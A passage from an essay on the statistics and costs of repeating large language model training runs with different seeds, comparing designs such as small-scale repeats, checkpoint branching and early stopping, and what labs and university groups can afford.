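| One run | 1.775 | 0 | 0 |
| Two equal runs | 1.785 | 0.010 | 5 |
| Four equal runs | 1.795 | 0.020 | 10 |
| Ten equal runs | 1.811 | 0.036 | 17 |
| One run with 90%, ten with 1% each | 1.777 | 0.001 | 1 |

Seventeen months is a long time in this industry, even though the differences in nats look tiny. The figures also extrapolate a long way, because the largest models used to fit the law had about 16 billion parameters and the optimal model here would have nearly 700 billion. Researchers at Epoch AI later re-estimated the same law and found a smaller increase in loss, about 0.006 nats for two runs and 0.024 for ten.

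Suppose the company has no idea which of two methods is better, and will use the better model from its experiment. If it picks a method at random, it loses half the difference between them on average. If it trains both at half size, it loses 0.010 nats but almost always identifies the better one, since σ for the loss is only a few thousandths of a nat. Training both is therefore worthwhile only if the methods differ by more than about 0.02 nats. Five runs of each would be worthwhile only if they differed by more than 0.07 nats, and a difference that large would be obvious from one run of each.

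On loss alone, then, the case against full-size repeats is convincing. Two trial runs at a hundredth of the size would raise the loss by less than 0.001 nats, provided that their ranking holds at full size. The calculation doesn't cover benchmark scores or refusal rates, which vary more between runs and don't follow the loss closely. It also leaves out any benefit to later models, although a company may use a good method for several generations.

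### Most of the budget already goes to experiments

About 90 percent of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to something other than final training runs. Some of it went to experiments, and a company could use more of its experiments to repeat runs without a larger budget. Some experiments may already be repeats, but companies rarely disclose how they allocate compute.

Such a switch would have a cost, because each repeat displaces an experiment on some new idea. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which the pace of software progress is proportional to

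(labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

If a company's experiments use 90 units of compute and it diverts 10 of them to repeat one final run, the compute left for new ideas falls by a ninth. Progress then falls to (8/9)^0.45, or about 95 percent, of its former rate. That 5 percent loss is real, but it is smaller if the repeat ever stops the company from building on a method that doesn't work. Diverting half of the compute would slow progress by 27 percent.

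Repeating a run with a new seed also takes much less staff time than developing a new model, because nobody has to invent or debug the recipe again. In a 2024 analysis, Epoch AI estimated that R&D staff accounted for 29 to 49 percent of the cost of developing models such as GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra.

A second full-size run also gives a company some protection against a failed run. Two of the ten largest models in the PolyPythias study went wrong during training. Nobody knows whether frontier models fail as often, but if they did, both runs would fail only 4 percent of the time. The second model might also be good enough to release in place of the first, although with a σ of 0.5 points, the better of two runs would beat an average one by less than 0.3 points on average.

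These arguments support more repeats among the experiments, but I don't think they support five full-size runs of each method. At a 10 percent share, those runs would use up everything the company now spends on experiments.

The compute budget is tighter for safety research. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes how Anthropic tracks its allocation of compute, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports the estimate for one week. If 6 percent is typical of the year, a single repeat of a run that takes 8 or 10 percent of R&D compute would use more compute than all of the company's safety work. Researchers comparing safety methods within such a budget will have to repeat something smaller than a full run.

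### Cheaper ways to repeat

The table below compares several designs for a company that will train one full-size model in any case. Costs are measured in full-size runs.

| Design | Extra cost | What it can estimate | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five full-size runs of each method | 9 | The effect and σ at full size | Nothing that varies only between seeds |
| Three baseline runs, one of the new method | 3 | The baseline's σ, and a large effect | The new method's σ |
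| Two to four full-size runs of each, stopping early | 3 to 7 | Whether there is a large effect | A precise size for the effect |
| Five runs of each at a tenth of the compute | 1 | The effect and σ at that scale | Any change in the effect with scale |
| Ten branches from a checkpoint at 90% of training | 0.9 | The effect of a late change on one parent | Early changes, and variation between parents |
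| Ten repeats of post-training | 0.9, if post-training takes 10% as much compute as pretraining | The effect of a post-training method on one parent | Variation between parents |

Repeating only the baseline is a poor way to test one new method, as the whole-lake example suggested. With four runs in all, the gap between the methods has to exceed 5.0 times the estimated σ if three are baseline runs, but only 4.3 times if each method gets two.

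When many new methods share baseline runs, the comparisons can be more precise with fewer runs in total. Testing nine methods once each against three shared baseline runs takes 12 runs and gives each comparison a standard error of 1.15σ, compared with 18 runs and 1.41σ if each method has its own baseline run. However, an unlucky set of shared baselines distorts all nine comparisons in the same direction. The baseline runs also need to be concurrent with the new ones, so a company can't keep reusing them for years.

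**Repeating runs at a tenth of the compute** shrinks the model and its training text by less than a factor of ten. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' law, the best model for that much compute has about 35 percent as many parameters and trains on 28 percent as much text. Ten such runs use as much compute as one full-size run, so a company with compute for one extra full-size run can choose between five small runs of each method and one large run of each. With σ at 0.5 points at both scales, the small runs give the more accurate estimate unless the difference between the methods changes by more than about 0.63 points between the scales. The small runs can also finish before the full-size run starts, so their results can inform it.

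**Branching from a checkpoint** requires (2n − 1)(1 − s) extra full-size runs, where n is the number of branches per method and s is the share of training that the branches have in common. Five branches per method require 4.5 extra runs if they split halfway through training and 0.9 if they split at 90 percent. Late branching is therefore an efficient way to answer questions about the last part of training, such as which text to use while the learning rate declines.

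**Repeating post-training** follows the same arithmetic, but the compute required varies widely. In its estimate for OpenAI, Epoch AI assumed that the early reasoning models took between 1 and 30 percent as much compute as the base models they started from. At 1 percent, nine extra repeats use less than a tenth of the compute of a pretraining run. At 30 percent, they use as much as 2.7 pretraining runs, and the saving over repeating everything is much smaller. Repeating post-training takes more compute as companies do more reinforcement learning.

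**Stopping early** requires checking the results before all the planned runs are complete. Testing at the usual 5 percent level at each check would raise the overall false alarm rate to about 8 percent with two checks and 14 percent with five. A stricter threshold keeps the overall rate at 5 percent. If σ is known and the company checks after two runs of each method and again after four, that threshold is 2.18 standard errors at both checks.

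If the true difference were 4σ, the company would stop at the first check 97 percent of the time, having trained four models instead of eight. If it were 2σ, the company would stop there 43 percent of the time and detect the difference 76 percent of the time overall, compared with 81 percent under a plan with no early check. If the methods were equally good, the company would nearly always train all eight models unless it also had a rule for giving up early.

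A company can also stop a single run early when the new method is doing badly. This is sensible if the loss has exploded but riskier if the new method is only slightly behind, because rankings can reverse late in training, as they did between the 10-minute and one-hour runs in Chavarro Polania's study.

I would prefer to run most of the repeats at about a tenth of full size, then use branches and post-training repeats to check the choices that come late anyway. Repeating the full run makes sense mainly when a company needs σ at full size and will reuse that estimate for many later decisions.

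### Who can afford which repeats

The cost of repeating a run falls quickly as runs get smaller. The next table estimates the cost of four published kinds of run, again assuming H100s at 35 percent of peak speed and $2 an hour. At 15 percent of peak speed, the low end of Denain and Wu's range for pretraining, every cost would more than double.

| Run | Arithmetic operations | One run | Ten runs |
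|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens (the largest in DataDecide) | 6 × 10²⁰ | $1,000 | $10,000 |
| 7 billion parameters, 210 billion tokens (Madaan and colleagues) | 9 × 10²¹ | $14,000 | $140,000 |
| OLMo 2, 32 billion parameters | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | $1.9 million | $19 million |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | $800 million | $8 billion |

A university group with $10,000 for computing could train five models per method at 1 billion parameters. It might need more money, since small groups seldom use their chips as efficiently as this estimate assumes. Bordt and Pawelczyk's single run with 1.5 billion parameters used eight GPUs for 15 days. At $2 an hour for each GPU, that is nearly $5,800, and ten such runs would cost about $58,000. The nanoGPT speedrun is a very good option for a group with less money. A run takes 2 minutes and 20 seconds on eight H100s and costs about 60 cents, so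 a student can compare two methods with eight seeds each for about $10.

An open laboratory such as the Allen Institute for AI, which trained OLMo 2, is in much the same position as a frontier company, though at a smaller scale. Training its largest model ten times would cost $19 million. For the price of one of those runs, it could train about 130 models of the size Madaan and colleagues used in their repeated runs, enough to compare a dozen methods with ten runs each.

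Open laboratories can also help by publishing intermediate checkpoints. Groups that could never pay for a large pretraining run can then branch from those checkpoints. Repeating the last 1 percent of training for the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 would cost about $19,000 per branch, if the group has access to a cluster large enough to hold the model.

Ten runs at 7 billion parameters would cost a frontier company very little. Epoch AI calculates that a lab with the equivalent of a million H100s could do dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at once, and it estimates that three companies had more than a million at the end of 2025. These companies also use their chips for other work, but they could still do five GPT-4-scale runs of each method, and they would learn a good deal about how σ behaves in large models.

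No company has published results from repeated training runs at frontier scale. The largest published repeats still appear to be Madaan and colleagues' ten models, each of which used about one fifty-thousandth of the compute of Grok 4.
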